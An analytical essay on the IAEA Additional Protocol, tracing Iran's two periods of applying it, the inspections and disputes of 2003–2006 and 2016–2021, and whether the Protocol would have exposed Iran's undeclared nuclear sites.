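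By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the latest version of this method for 45 states, all of which had a Protocol and had already received the broader conclusion. It was still adapting the method for other states, including those without a Protocol, so the latest version was not yet in use for the states where undeclared work would be hardest to rule out.

### Who has a Protocol and who does not

Adoption was slow at first. In a 2002 booklet, the IAEA counted only 27 states with a Protocol in force or provisionally applied. By 30 June 2025, it counted 144 states with one in force, 138 of which had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Another 47 had some kind of safeguards agreement but no Protocol in force. The EU reported that Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, which would bring the total to at least 146 if no state had withdrawn.

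Most countries with significant nuclear work have an Additional Protocol in force, but the exceptions are important. In 2020, Carlson and colleagues counted 63 states with both a comprehensive agreement and nuclear facilities, of which 54 had a Protocol in force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, a status list for the end of 2024, shows that Iran signed in 2003 and Belarus and Malaysia in 2005, but none had brought a Protocol into force. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela are not on the list, so they had not reached the first stage, approval by the Board.

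Brazil objects partly on principle. According to the Japanese peace project Hiroshima for Peace, it opposes making the Protocol the standard for IAEA safeguards because the Protocol is voluntary. On this view, a state that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and other governments should not treat it as falling short for declining to accept more. The EU disagrees and calls the two agreements together "the current verification standard". South Africa, which has had a Protocol since 2002, wants every state to adopt one but agrees that the choice is voluntary.

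Brazil is right about the law, since a Protocol binds a state only if that state consents. But the IAEA has few ways to look for undeclared work without one. Governments that supply nuclear technology can press holdouts to accept a Protocol by making it a condition of cooperation.

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear deal in July 2026 that does not require an Additional Protocol, although IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said the planned inspection measures came close to one, as Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reported. In November he called the measures "very satisfactory". The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report, noted that Grossi was then running for UN secretary-general and needed at least US acquiescence.

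The inspection text that Reuters saw has the same notice periods as the Protocol. Inspectors could visit any place on a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already on such a site. Saudi Arabia would also promise to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel only at covered sites. But inspectors could make short-notice visits only to declared sites, so they could not use them to check whether Saudi Arabia was enriching or reprocessing elsewhere. For that, the IAEA would probably have to request a special inspection.

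## Iran applies the Protocol twice and stops twice

Iran has never ratified the Additional Protocol but has applied it twice, for about 26 months from December 2003 and for about five years from January 2016. The legal basis was different the second time, and inspectors seem to have used the Protocol much more heavily.

### A promise to act as if the Protocol were in force

Iran's ambassador and ElBaradei signed the Protocol on 18 December 2003. According to the IAEA's *Iran Signs Additional Protocol on Nuclear Safeguards* (2003), Iran had said it was already following the text. Inspectors had made their first complementary visits in the ten days before the signing.

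Under Article 17, a state that has not yet ratified the Protocol may declare that it will apply it provisionally. According to a United Nations treaty handbook, a state that does this voluntarily gives the treaty's obligations legal effect and may end the arrangement at any time. The obligations are binding until it does. Delegations in a 2015 General Assembly debate generally agreed that provisional application produces legal effects, according to a later United Nations report. A state applying the Protocol provisionally therefore breaks international law if it turns inspectors away from a building that the Protocol entitles them to see, whereas a state that has only promised to act as if the Protocol were in force breaks a promise.

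The IAEA (2020) describes Iran's first period of applying the Protocol as voluntary implementation and the second as provisional application under Article 17(b). Iran had blurred this distinction in May 2004 by telling the IAEA that it was applying the Protocol voluntarily, as a confidence-building measure "in the context of Article 17". The UK government later combined the two terms when it wrote that Iran had not been "provisionally implementing" the Protocol since February 2006.

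The IAEA's reading, that Iran did not legally bind itself in 2003, is the better one because Iran consistently called its cooperation voluntary. The Board also recorded in March 2004 that Iran had "voluntarily committed itself" to follow the Protocol. Public statements can bind a state, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 1974 that France's statements about ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere did so. But that ruling depended on France's intention to be bound. On the IAEA's reading, Iran had no legal obligation to continue, which made its exit in 2006 fairly easy.

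### What Iran declared

Iran submitted its first declaration under the Protocol on 21 May 2004, four weeks before the deadline. IAEA staff had travelled to Iran the previous week to explain how to prepare it. Iran wrote that it had made "every reasonable effort" in the limited time and was open to requests for clarification. The IAEA (2004) discussed its comments with Iran in July, August and October. Iran revised the declaration several times and sent an update in September.

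Declarations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how complete this one was. Iran was still disclosing parts of its centrifuge programme at the time. In October 2003, it had promised the IAEA a full chronology of its centrifuge research, but it left out its drawings of the P-2 and its work on that design, which was more advanced than the P-1 centrifuges at Natanz. The Board deplored the omission in March 2004.

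Iran had also said a private workshop in Tehran made all the P-2 parts. It later acknowledged that it had imported some magnets and had made the rotors at a site belonging to its Defence Industries Organization. On 30 May 2004, nine days after submitting the declaration, Iran gave the IAEA details of the imports. The contractor had asked a European middleman about buying 4,000 magnets, a large number for what Iran described as a small research project. He told inspectors he had mentioned possible even larger orders to interest the supplier.

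None of this proves that the May declaration was false. Iran said that the P-2 research had ended in July 2003, and the Protocol mainly requires states to declare current work. A state can therefore submit a complete declaration without explaining what it did several years earlier. The IAEA needed that history to establish whether Iran had admitted to everything, but much of it fell outside the Protocol.

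Iran also missed a deadline under its ordinary safeguards rules. By December 2004, it was digging underground at the Isfahan conversion plant. It gave the IAEA design information that month, but the rule it had accepted in 2003 required it to do so when it decided to build.

### Complementary visits and what they settled

IAEA reports mention at least 11 complementary visits between December 2003 and February 2006. The IAEA described the earliest in February 2004. The UN Secretary-General forwarded reports that mention some of the later visits to the Security Council in *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006).

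- December 2003: the nuclear centre at Isfahan, and Karaj, where Iran stored radioactive waste and old equipment.
- January 2004: the Kalaye Electric workshop, and hot cells at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories.
- March 2005: the heavy water plant at Arak.
- September to November 2005: three visits, with no places named.
- November 2005 to February 2006: three more places, also unnamed.

Inspectors could now visit the Arak plant, which the 1974 agreement did not cover, and Kalaye Electric, where Iran had resisted them in 2003.

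The biggest question that access left open at Kalaye Electric was the source of uranium enriched to 36 per cent, far above the 1.2 per cent that Iran said it had reached with centrifuges. Inspectors found it almost entirely in one room and on a balancing machine that had once stood in the workshop. Iran blamed imported centrifuge parts, but inspectors found only negligible traces of 36 per cent enriched uranium on them. The IAEA thought the contamination suggested that more than trace amounts had been present.

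In May 2005, another country gave the IAEA centrifuge components to test, and inspectors later sampled a centrifuge that a member state had received from the same supply network. The results tended to support Iran's account that most of the highly enriched uranium particles found in Iran had come from abroad. In April 2006, the IAEA still could not explain the low-enriched particles.

Inspectors learned more about the programme by visiting workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran had named these workshops in October 2003 and supplied their locations when the IAEA asked. Most belonged to military industrial organisations. In January 2004, inspectors learned that Kalaye Electric had two subsidiaries, Farayand Technique near Isfahan and Pars Trash in Tehran. Iran described Farayand as a quality control centre for the Natanz machines, but it was also equipped to test and assemble centrifuges.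 The IAEA called its access to the workshops "managed", a term from the Protocol, but listed these visits separately from complementary access, so it is unclear whether Iran admitted the inspectors under the Protocol or as a separate voluntary step.

Inspectors made progress on some other questions, mainly by using nuclear material, records and equipment that Iran presented to them. Iran had said that its laser experiments enriched uranium to slightly above 3 per cent. Laboratory records showed a highest average of 8 per cent and a peak of 13 per cent, although the amounts were only milligrams. In May 2004, Iran also accepted that its plutonium experiments had produced about 100 milligrams, 500 times its original estimate of 200 micrograms. The higher figure is still only one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. By November 2004, the IAEA was satisfied enough with Iran's account of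 its laser programme to treat further checks as routine.

The IAEA reported that month that Iran had provided timely access under both agreements since December 2003, although information sometimes came slowly and only after requests. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Restricted Inspectors, IAEA Says* quoted an IAEA document stating that inspectors on one visit could not use the agency's cameras or their own electronic equipment, although Iran had claimed to be giving "full and unrestricted access". When Iranian officials met inspectors, Iran kept the tapes in the country under IAEA seal, which made it harder for analysts in Vienna to assess what the officials had said.

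### Voluntary visits to military sites

Iran let inspectors visit some military sites as a "transparency" measure, which both sides treated as separate from the Protocol. Iran did not accept any duty to allow these visits. They are easy to confuse with complementary access because the two took place during roughly the same period and inspectors collected environmental samples in both cases.

The first visit was to Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran that press reports had linked to enrichment. Inspectors went to three places there on 5 October 2003, more than a month before Iran promised to follow the Protocol. They saw no work they could link directly to enrichment and found no sign of nuclear material in their samples.

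Access took longer at Parchin, a military site south-east of Tehran. By October 2004, the IAEA was asking to visit. In December, a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran was willing to talk but had no obligation to open military sites, and that it was "not a matter of unlimited commitments", according to AFP's *Iran signals military sites off limits to UN nuclear inspectors* (2004). In January 2005, Iran let inspectors choose one of the four areas they wanted to see, and they entered five buildings there. They then asked to see another area, which Iran let them visit on 1 November. The IAEA found no nuclear material on either visit and saw nothing unusual in the buildings.

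Iran had enough time between the two Parchin visits to empty a building. The clean samples are still reasonable evidence that nobody had handled uranium in the buildings inspectors saw, but they are much weaker evidence against other work there, such as testing explosives.

Inspectors learned least at Lavisan-Shian, a former defence research site in Tehran. Iran said the city authorities had begun demolishing it in December 2003, after a dispute with the defence ministry over the land. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2004, the buildings were gone. Soil and plant samples contained no nuclear material, but the IAEA warned that any would be very hard to detect after the demolition. Iran later supplied documents about the land dispute. The IAEA found them consistent with Iran's explanation, but they did not help inspectors verify what the buildings had been used for.

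The IAEA acknowledged in 2004, and again in February 2006, that its authority to investigate possible weapons work was limited unless there was some link to nuclear material. It nevertheless wanted answers about several matters of this kind:

- A physics research centre at Lavisan-Shian had tried to buy equipment that could be useful for enrichment. Iran said it was for a university.
- Iran had a 15-page document on making uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used in weapons. Iran said its suppliers had provided it unasked, let inspectors read and seal it, but refused to give them a copy.
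- The IAEA had information about alleged studies of uranium conversion, high explosives and the design of a missile re-entry vehicle. Iran called the allegations baseless and declined to discuss the explosives or the missile.

Iran objected that these requests had no limit. In a reply that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 7 March 2006 received from the Permanent Mission* (2006), it complained that nobody had defined "full transparency" and that each concession led to another request. It also pointed out that more than 30 samples from military sites had revealed no nuclear material. Iran argued that any further powers would have to come from new negotiations between member states.

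Iran was right that it had no clear legal duty to provide this access, and the IAEA itself said its requests went beyond both agreements. But the agency was trying to reconstruct almost two decades of secret work, much of it with few surviving records, and it could not do that just by visiting places as they were in 2005.

### Why Iran stopped in February 2006

The crisis began over enrichment, which Iran had voluntarily suspended in 2003. The Board had accepted that the suspension was not legally binding. On 3 January 2006, Iran announced that it would resume research, and a week later it removed IAEA seals at Natanz, Farayand Technique and Pars Trash. The Board called a special meeting for 2 February.

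In a message published as *IAEA Special Board of Governors Meeting* (Larijani 2006), the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council warned ElBaradei against referring the case to the UN Security Council. Larijani wrote that a referral would destroy Iran's confidence in its negotiations with the Europeans, and that a law passed by parliament would then require the government to end all its voluntary cooperation. He also argued that a referral had no legal or technical basis, since Iran's cooperation with inspectors had increased.

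Larijani had a point about the inspections. Two days earlier, the IAEA's head of safeguards had told the Board that Iran continued to act as if the Protocol were in force and was providing declarations and access on time. But the Board could still refer the case, because it had found in September 2005 that Iran's earlier breaches amounted to non-compliance.

The Board adopted its resolution on 4 February by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) lists Russia and China among the supporters and Cuba, Syria and Venezuela as the opponents. The resolution called on Iran to suspend enrichment again, reconsider the Arak reactor and give inspectors wider access to people, documents and military workshops. It also called on Iran to ratify the Protocol and to keep following it in the meantime. ElBaradei reported the case to the Security Council the same day.

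In a letter reproduced in Iran Watch's *Ahmadinejad* (2006), President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad ordered officials to stop applying the Protocol from 5 February, against the Board's wishes. He accused the Board of giving in to political pressure from several countries and violating Iran's rights. He also cited the law that parliament had passed in late 2005 instead of ratifying the Protocol.

Iran formally notified the IAEA in writing on 6 February that its commitments would from then on rest only on the 1974 agreement. It asked the agency to schedule inspections on that basis and to remove any additional seals and cameras by mid-February.

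| Measure | After Iran's letter of 6 February 2006 |
|---|---|
| Wider declarations under the Protocol | Ended |
| Complementary access | Ended |
| Voluntary access to military sites | Ended |
| Seals and cameras beyond the normal ones | The IAEA reduced its measures at the Isfahan conversion plant on 12 February |
| Accounting, seals and cameras at declared plants | Continued, including for all the uranium hexafluoride made at Isfahan and the enrichment process at the Natanz pilot plant |
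| Checks on design information | Continued; inspectors visited the Arak reactor in February and April, and the large Natanz plant in April |

Inspectors could still check what Iran declared. On 13 April, Iran told them it had enriched uranium to 3.6 per cent at Natanz. They took samples five days later, and the results tended to confirm the figure. Outside the pilot plant, however, they could no longer monitor Iran's centrifuge research effectively, because Iran had removed the seals from the parts and raw materials. It did so in January, before it stopped applying the Protocol.

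In its February report, the IAEA concluded that Iran had accounted for all its declared nuclear material and that inspectors had seen no diversion to weapons. But it could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. It had taken the same position in November 2004, while Iran was applying the Protocol, so Iran had no such assurance to lose when it stopped. The IAEA explained that reaching that conclusion normally takes time and would take longer in Iran because of its history of concealment and the unanswered questions about its military.

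By April the IAEA had found no undeclared nuclear material beyond the small quantities it had already reported, but it wrote that it was "unable to make progress" towards an assurance that there was none. Without the Protocol, it expected less access to activities that involve no nuclear material, such as laser research and making centrifuge parts. The agency had previously classed some subjects, including the laser programme, as routine because it expected to keep checking them under both the safeguards agreement and the Protocol. It now warned that these checks would suffer too.

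On 27 April, Iran said it would continue ordinary inspections and settle the remaining questions if its case stayed with the IAEA, and promised a timetable within three weeks. It repeated that it had fully cooperated for three years, including about 2,000 person-days of inspections. But in February and April it had refused to discuss several questions about its centrifuges because it considered them outside the 1974 agreement.

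Iran did not apply the Protocol again for almost ten years, and in March 2007 it went back to the older rule on design information. It relied on that rule in September 2009, when it told the IAEA about an enrichment plant under construction at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant a few days later.

### Provisional application under the 2015 nuclear deal

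The July 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Iran began applying the Protocol provisionally, this time under Article 17(b), on 16 January 2016, the day the main limits and the sanctions relief took effect. Under the deal, Iran was due to seek its parliament's approval to ratify the Protocol in October 2023.

The deal gave inspectors powers that the Protocol did not. They could monitor the production of centrifuge rotors and follow uranium concentrate from the mill. Unlike the Protocol, the deal also set deadlines for resolving disputes over access to undeclared places. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access within 14 days, a commission of the deal's members had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had three days to carry it out.

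In 2019 the IAEA carried out 432 inspections in Iran, up from 385 in 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*. It also made 33 complementary visits there, about 22 per cent of the 149 it made worldwide. The visits to Iran averaged nearly three a month, whereas at least 11 appear in IAEA reports for the whole of the first period. The comparison is approximate because the true number for the first period may be higher.

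Tirone (2020), in *Iran Atomic Inspections Continued at a Record Pace Last Year*, put the total inspection effort in 2019 at 1,103 person-days. Iran's own figure for the three years up to April 2006 averages less than 700 a year. The 2019 figure doesn't measure the effect of the Protocol alone, because the IAEA was also verifying Iran's commitments under the deal (IAEA, *Report by the Director General on Safeguards Implementation for 2019*, 2020).

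In March 2020, the IAEA reported that it had questions about possible nuclear material and activities at three places Iran had not declared. Iran refused for months to let inspectors into two of them, then allowed inspectors to take samples in August and September. Laboratories found particles of processed uranium in the samples from both places. Inspectors had already found such particles in 2019 at another undeclared place, a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran.

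The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the deal's enrichment limits in 2019. In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the Protocol unless it soon obtained sanctions relief. Iran stopped applying both the Protocol and the newer rule on design information on 23 February 2021. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also traces the Protocol decision to parliament and the US sanctions.

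Whether Iran could lawfully stop in this way is less clear than in 2006. According to the United Nations handbook, provisional application may end at any time. But the handbook also refers to the Vienna Convention on treaties, under which a state ends provisional application by announcing that it does not intend to join the treaty. Iran made no such announcement, so a strict reading of the convention would have left it bound by the Protocol. The legal question made little practical difference, because inspectors could not use the Protocol unless Iran let them.

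The 1974 agreement continued to work at declared plants. Iran first enriched uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, two months after it stopped applying the Protocol. Inspectors could measure the growing stock of this uranium for the next four years because Iran produced it at plants they were already inspecting. But they no longer had the Protocol's access to other places, and they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

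### After the bombing of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, largely because Iran had not explained the uranium at the undeclared sites. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and this time Iran restricted ordinary inspections too. Under a law that took effect in early July, inspections needed approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

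In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement void in November, after UN sanctions had returned and the IAEA's Board had demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

In November 2026, inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites and were visiting only the Bushehr power plant. They had lost much more access than in 2006 or 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Protocol but inspectors could still count its declared uranium.

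Inspectors can make little use of Iran's declaration of the new Isfahan plant until they know exactly where it is, because they need the location to check the design or choose where to take measurements. In 2003, by contrast, ElBaradei could visit the newly declared plants at Natanz.

Iranian officials have cited the threat of further attacks and argued that the IAEA has no procedure for inspecting bombed facilities. Their security concerns are understandable, since attackers have struck twice and inspectors would learn what had survived. But the safeguards agreement doesn't exempt damaged plants. Under paragraph 68 of the model text, a state must report without delay if unusual circumstances suggest that it may have lost nuclear material, or if a change in containment has made unauthorised removal possible. Damage to a plant that held highly enriched uranium could meet either condition,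 so Iran may owe the IAEA more information about the bombed sites than it normally would.

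## Would the Protocol have found the sites?

Iran had no Protocol while it was building at Natanz and Arak, so nobody can be certain what inspectors would have found with one. If Iran had brought a Protocol into force on 1 January 1999, the year it first tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye Electric, its first expanded declaration would have been due by the end of June 1999, about three years before the press reports on Natanz and Arak. What inspectors learned would have depended mostly on whether Iran told the truth.

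### What Iran would have had to declare

The Protocol covers most of the undeclared work, though under quite different provisions:

| Activity | Relevant Protocol provision | What an honest declaration would have shown | What a false one would have left to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge work at Kalaye Electric | Enrichment research; making rotor tubes; assembling centrifuges | The workshop's address and the kind of work done there | Imported parts, and uranium traces from 1999 on |
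| Heavy water plant at Arak | Approved ten-year plans; heavy water production once it began | The plant and possibly the planned reactor | A large building site with no uranium |
| The two plants at Natanz | Approved ten-year plans | Iran's intention to enrich uranium at home | Construction work and purchases of centrifuge parts |
| Unreported laboratories at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre | Description of every building on a nuclear site | The use of each building | Uranium, plutonium and traces of both |
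| Laser plant at Lashkar Ab'ad | Enrichment research | The site and its purpose | Imported equipment, and uranium traces from October 2002 on |
| Uranium imported in 1991 | None for the import itself, which Iran already had to report | Nothing beyond what the 1974 agreement required | The uranium, in a building inspectors could now ask to see |

An honest declaration would have made the biggest difference at Kalaye Electric. Under the Protocol, Iran would have had to report its centrifuge work there in 1999 even if the workshop had never held any uranium. Iran might still not have had to report some suppliers that made only casings or bearings.

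The Protocol covers the large plants less well. A state must declare places that produce heavy water, but the Arak plant was still under construction in 2003. A state must also describe every building on its nuclear sites, but Natanz was not yet a declared site. Iran would therefore have had to reveal both projects mainly through its ten-year plans, and it could have claimed that the appropriate authorities had not approved those plans. The stricter rule on design information, which is not part of the Protocol, was a more direct remedy for Natanz.

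If Iran had lied, the Protocol would probably have helped most at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre. Inspectors already visited the reactor there. The centre's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories held undeclared uranium and the separated plutonium, and Iran did laser enrichment experiments at the centre in 1999 and 2000. Under the Protocol, inspectors visiting the reactor could have asked to see other buildings on the site at two hours' notice, without needing a specific suspicion. Iran might have drawn the site boundary to exclude the laboratories, but that would have been hard to justify inside a single research centre.

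Trade reports would have been less useful. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department during the 2003 investigation, describes in *IAEA Safeguards* (2008) a 1998 contract for a Russian supplier to provide equipment for Lashkar Ab'ad. The supplier never delivered the whole system, but IAEA experts later judged that, if complete, it could have produced highly enriched uranium. Russia had no Protocol in force at the time, so no Protocol required it to report the exports. Even with a Protocol in force, Iran would have had to confirm such imports only if the IAEA asked. Goldschmidt wants exporters and importers to report all such transfers routinely.

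### Four steps to finding a hidden site

Finding a site that a state has left out of its declaration takes four steps. Inspectors need a sign that something is wrong, a location, access before the state can remove the evidence, and evidence when they arrive. If each probability assumes that the previous steps have succeeded, multiplying them gives the chance of finding the site. The numbers here are invented:

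| Step | Without a Protocol | With a Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A sign that something is wrong | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A location | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Access in time | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Evidence on arrival | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Without a Protocol: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06

With a Protocol: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22

In this example, the Protocol makes detection more than three times as likely, mostly because of better access. But inspectors still miss the site almost four times out of five. Guaranteed access would raise the chance of detection only from 0.22 to 0.24, whereas being certain to learn the location would raise it to 0.43. Even if the other three steps always succeeded, inspectors would find only half the sites, because they would not know where the others were. If a site is so well hidden that inspectors have only a 0.1 chance of learning its location, the chance of detection with the Protocol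 is about 0.04.

Inspectors may get more than one year to find a site. If they had an independent 22 per cent chance each year, they would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding it within five years, compared with 27 per cent without a Protocol. In practice the years are not independent, because inspectors are likely to miss a workshop every year if nobody outside the programme knows where it is.

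*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the same dependence on outside information. Inspectors identify suspect sites from the little information they have themselves and from voluntary tips by national intelligence agencies, then investigate. Baker writes that these investigations happen much more often under the Protocol because the political bar to an inspection is much lower. This supports the higher figure for access, but the Protocol does not require anyone to provide tips.

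Even the 0.9 for access may be too high if a state is determined to resist. Goldschmidt points out that the Protocol sets no deadline for the state to provide access the IAEA has requested. The 24 hours are only the minimum notice the agency must give. A state could also argue that an allegation, especially one from an opposition group, does not raise a genuine question about its declaration. In 2020, Iran kept inspectors out of two undeclared places for months while provisionally applying the Protocol. With access at 0.5, the result falls to 0.12, which is still twice the figure without a Protocol.

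The evidence inspectors can gather depends on what the state was doing. At an undeclared location, they are at first allowed to collect only environmental samples, which can take months to analyse. According to Goldschmidt, this is why the IAEA agreed to a voluntary "visit" to the Parchin military site, during which inspectors could look around, instead of requesting complementary access.

It is unclear whether the Protocol would have covered the suspected tests at Parchin. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested conventional explosives there that could trigger a nuclear explosion. François Nicoullaud, France's ambassador to Iran in 2003, argued in 2015 that such tests fell outside the Protocol if they used no uranium or plutonium. The Israeli research institute INSS (2022) called the sampling at Parchin in September 2015 "entirely unsatisfactory" and wrote that Iran had since refused any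 more there. Iran had not yet resumed applying the Protocol that September, so the episode is weak evidence of how well the Protocol works. It does show that inspectors may learn little from samples taken years after the suspected tests.

### What exposed Iran's programme in 2003

The best argument against giving the Protocol too much credit is that most of Iran's concealment was exposed between February and November 2003, before Iran signed it. Press reports, published allegations and a supplier's government led inspectors to much of what Iran had hidden. Inspectors used their ordinary powers to take the samples that discredited Iran's account of the conversion experiments.

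Diplomatic pressure also produced much of the access that inspectors gained. In November 2003, the IAEA reported that Iran's policy of concealment had continued until the previous month. Faced with the Board's deadline, Iran then gave inspectors access to every location they asked to visit. It also made people available for interviews, which the Protocol would not have required.

Outsiders supplied most of the signs and locations of the undeclared sites. Inspectors obtained access and evidence without the Protocol, but the delay gave Iran time to dismantle the equipment at Lashkar Ab'ad.

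The Protocol's limits became clearer once Iran was following it. In February 2006, the IAEA wrote that its ability to reconstruct the history of Iran's programme would be limited without "full transparency" beyond the safeguards agreement and the Protocol, including access to people and documents.

The IAEA wanted, among other documents, a handwritten page recording a foreign intermediary's 1987 offer of centrifuge technology. Iran showed it to inspectors in January 2005 but would not give them a copy until October 2007. Goldschmidt thought that inspectors might have been able to identify its author from the original. He noted that neither the safeguards agreement nor the Protocol explicitly gave the IAEA the right to obtain original documents or interview people.

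Inspectors could still find contradictions in Iran's account by measuring what Iran presented to them. In 2005 and early 2006, the IAEA analysed discs of plutonium from Iran's experiments. The plutonium on eight of them had a significantly lower share of the isotope plutonium-240 than the solution Iran said it had come from. Measurements of the leftover uranium targets also indicated that Iran had irradiated them for longer than its figures implied. Iran offered explanations, which the IAEA was still assessing.

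Goldschmidt proposed a temporary, stronger protocol for states that had broken their safeguards agreements. The state would have to provide access to places, people and documents within 24 hours, and inspectors would not be limited to sampling. The UN Security Council would agree in advance to impose these terms whenever the IAEA reported a state for non-compliance and requested the stronger protocol. Goldschmidt thought that under this rule, the Board would most likely have reported Iran in November 2003 instead of February 2006.

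That would have been better timing, since Iran did not yet have a working conversion plant or a commercial enrichment plant. But the proposal would have required the Security Council's permanent members to bind themselves before they knew which country was involved. Iran might also have refused. In December 2006, the Security Council made the Board's demands legally binding, including a return to the Protocol, but Iran did not apply the Protocol again for more than nine years.

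### What the Protocol would have changed

The Protocol's supporters can reply that the events of 2003 depended on luck. If nobody had revealed Natanz in 2002, Iran could have continued its enrichment research at Kalaye Electric without being asked whether it had filed a false declaration.

A Protocol would have made that secrecy much riskier. Iran's excuse was that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but never used uranium. If a Protocol had been in force since 1999, that claim would probably have amounted to admitting a breach, because Iran would have had to declare the research there, and the IAEA would not have had to find uranium first.

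By August 2002, Iran would also have submitted a declaration and three annual updates. If all four omitted the centrifuge work, inspectors could have compared them with suppliers' records, satellite images and accounts from Iran's staff. This might not have exposed the omission, but Iran would have had to keep many more statements consistent than if it had said nothing.

Access would also have depended less on Iran's goodwill. With a Protocol, Iran could not have argued that it had no duty to allow sampling at Kalaye Electric. It could still have stalled or refused, but doing so would have broken an agreement. This is probably why the IAEA, despite its progress that year, called a Protocol combined with full transparency "indispensable" for checking Iran's programme. The Stimson Center similarly warns that a future deal limiting Iran's enrichment without a legally binding Protocol would leave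 critical gaps in verification.

Baker found no known major failures in states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the stronger system, and nobody can count the sites inspectors have not found. States with something to hide may also be less willing to accept a Protocol.

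The last problem also applies to the counterfactual. A government that planned to build Natanz in secret had good reason not to accept a Protocol in 1999, and not having one would have attracted little attention because few states had one then.

### Other explanations for the failure

Inspectors might have discovered more under the 1974 agreement if they had been more suspicious. Their experience in Iraq suggests that they had become used to a narrow routine. The Washington Institute quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led IAEA inspectors in Iraq, as saying that they had visited only three or four buildings at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre before the 1991 Gulf War. Afterwards they found a whole research area there that they had never entered. The institute attributes this to the legal limits on routine inspections, so Tuwaitha is also evidence for the Protocol.

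Trevor Findlay's 2015 study for Harvard's Belfer Center puts more weight on the agency's culture. Inspectors tended not to report problems they could not solve, because they wanted to give the state a chance to resolve them first. They also treated information from states as confidential and kept reports to a minimum. The study cites David Kay, an inspector in Iraq, who recalled that the draft report on the first inspection after the war would have affirmed that the team had seen everything and Iraq had nothing. The IAEA never issued it, because the second inspection uncovered major undeclared work.

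The IAEA seems to have been similarly patient with Iran. Iran imported 531 tonnes of uranium concentrate in 1982 but did not report it to the IAEA until 1990. It disclosed the two Isfahan laboratories in 1993 but took another five years to report some of the experiments there, after what the IAEA called "lengthy discussions". Even without the Protocol, inspectors could have pressed Iran harder about these experiments and the large process losses it then claimed.

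During a visit to the unfinished Isfahan conversion plant in 2002, inspectors saw that Iran had changed a production line for depleted uranium metal into one for natural uranium metal. More inquisitive inspectors might well have exposed the conversion experiments years earlier, but they would have been less likely to find Natanz or Kalaye Electric, which were not at the nuclear centres they routinely visited.

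The IAEA could also have demanded a special inspection at Kalaye Electric in 2003. It had a named location and reason to think Iran's information was inadequate, which is one of the two grounds for such an inspection. ElBaradei asked for cooperation instead. In June he told the Board that he continued "to call on Iran to permit us" to take samples, according to the Acronym Institute.

By then the IAEA had largely stopped using special inspections. Heinonen (2010), in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, counts only two attempts, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The Board had decided that they should be used "in rare occasions only", and some people came to see them as a good option in theory that was never needed. Heinonen argues that the agency should use them whenever it reaches an impasse. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) also argued for one in Syria, saying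 it would make the IAEA's requests for access legally binding.

Arms Control Law warns against treating special inspections like the challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a member can name almost any site in another member state, which is legally obliged to admit inspectors. For a special inspection, the IAEA must show that one of two grounds applies. But Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) quotes a history of the 1970s negotiations, which says European delegations accepted unlimited access in a special inspection if the state agreed to it. The history describes a decision by the Board as an alternative to the state's agreement.

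In September 2003, the Board came close to using this power. Its resolution demanded "unrestricted access" to "whatever locations the Agency deems necessary", as quoted in an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The Board also called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent", the phrase it had used for North Korea, but it did not formally order a special inspection. By then inspectors had taken their samples at Kalaye Electric.

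If ElBaradei had demanded a special inspection in March, inspectors might have taken samples before Iran altered the workshop. But Iran might instead have refused, as North Korea did, and ended the cooperation that later produced most of the disclosures. His decision to wait is therefore defensible, and it can explain only a few months of delay in 2003. Before August 2002, the IAEA does not seem to have had a specific secret site in Iran that it could ask to inspect.

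Other governments may have had that information, since former officials say the United States already knew about some of Iran's secret work. Ford's history for the Hudson Institute suggests that the IAEA's request to visit Kalaye Electric was based on intelligence from one or more member states. The IAEA's Statute invites members to share information but lets them judge what would help, and intelligence agencies have reasons to protect their sources.

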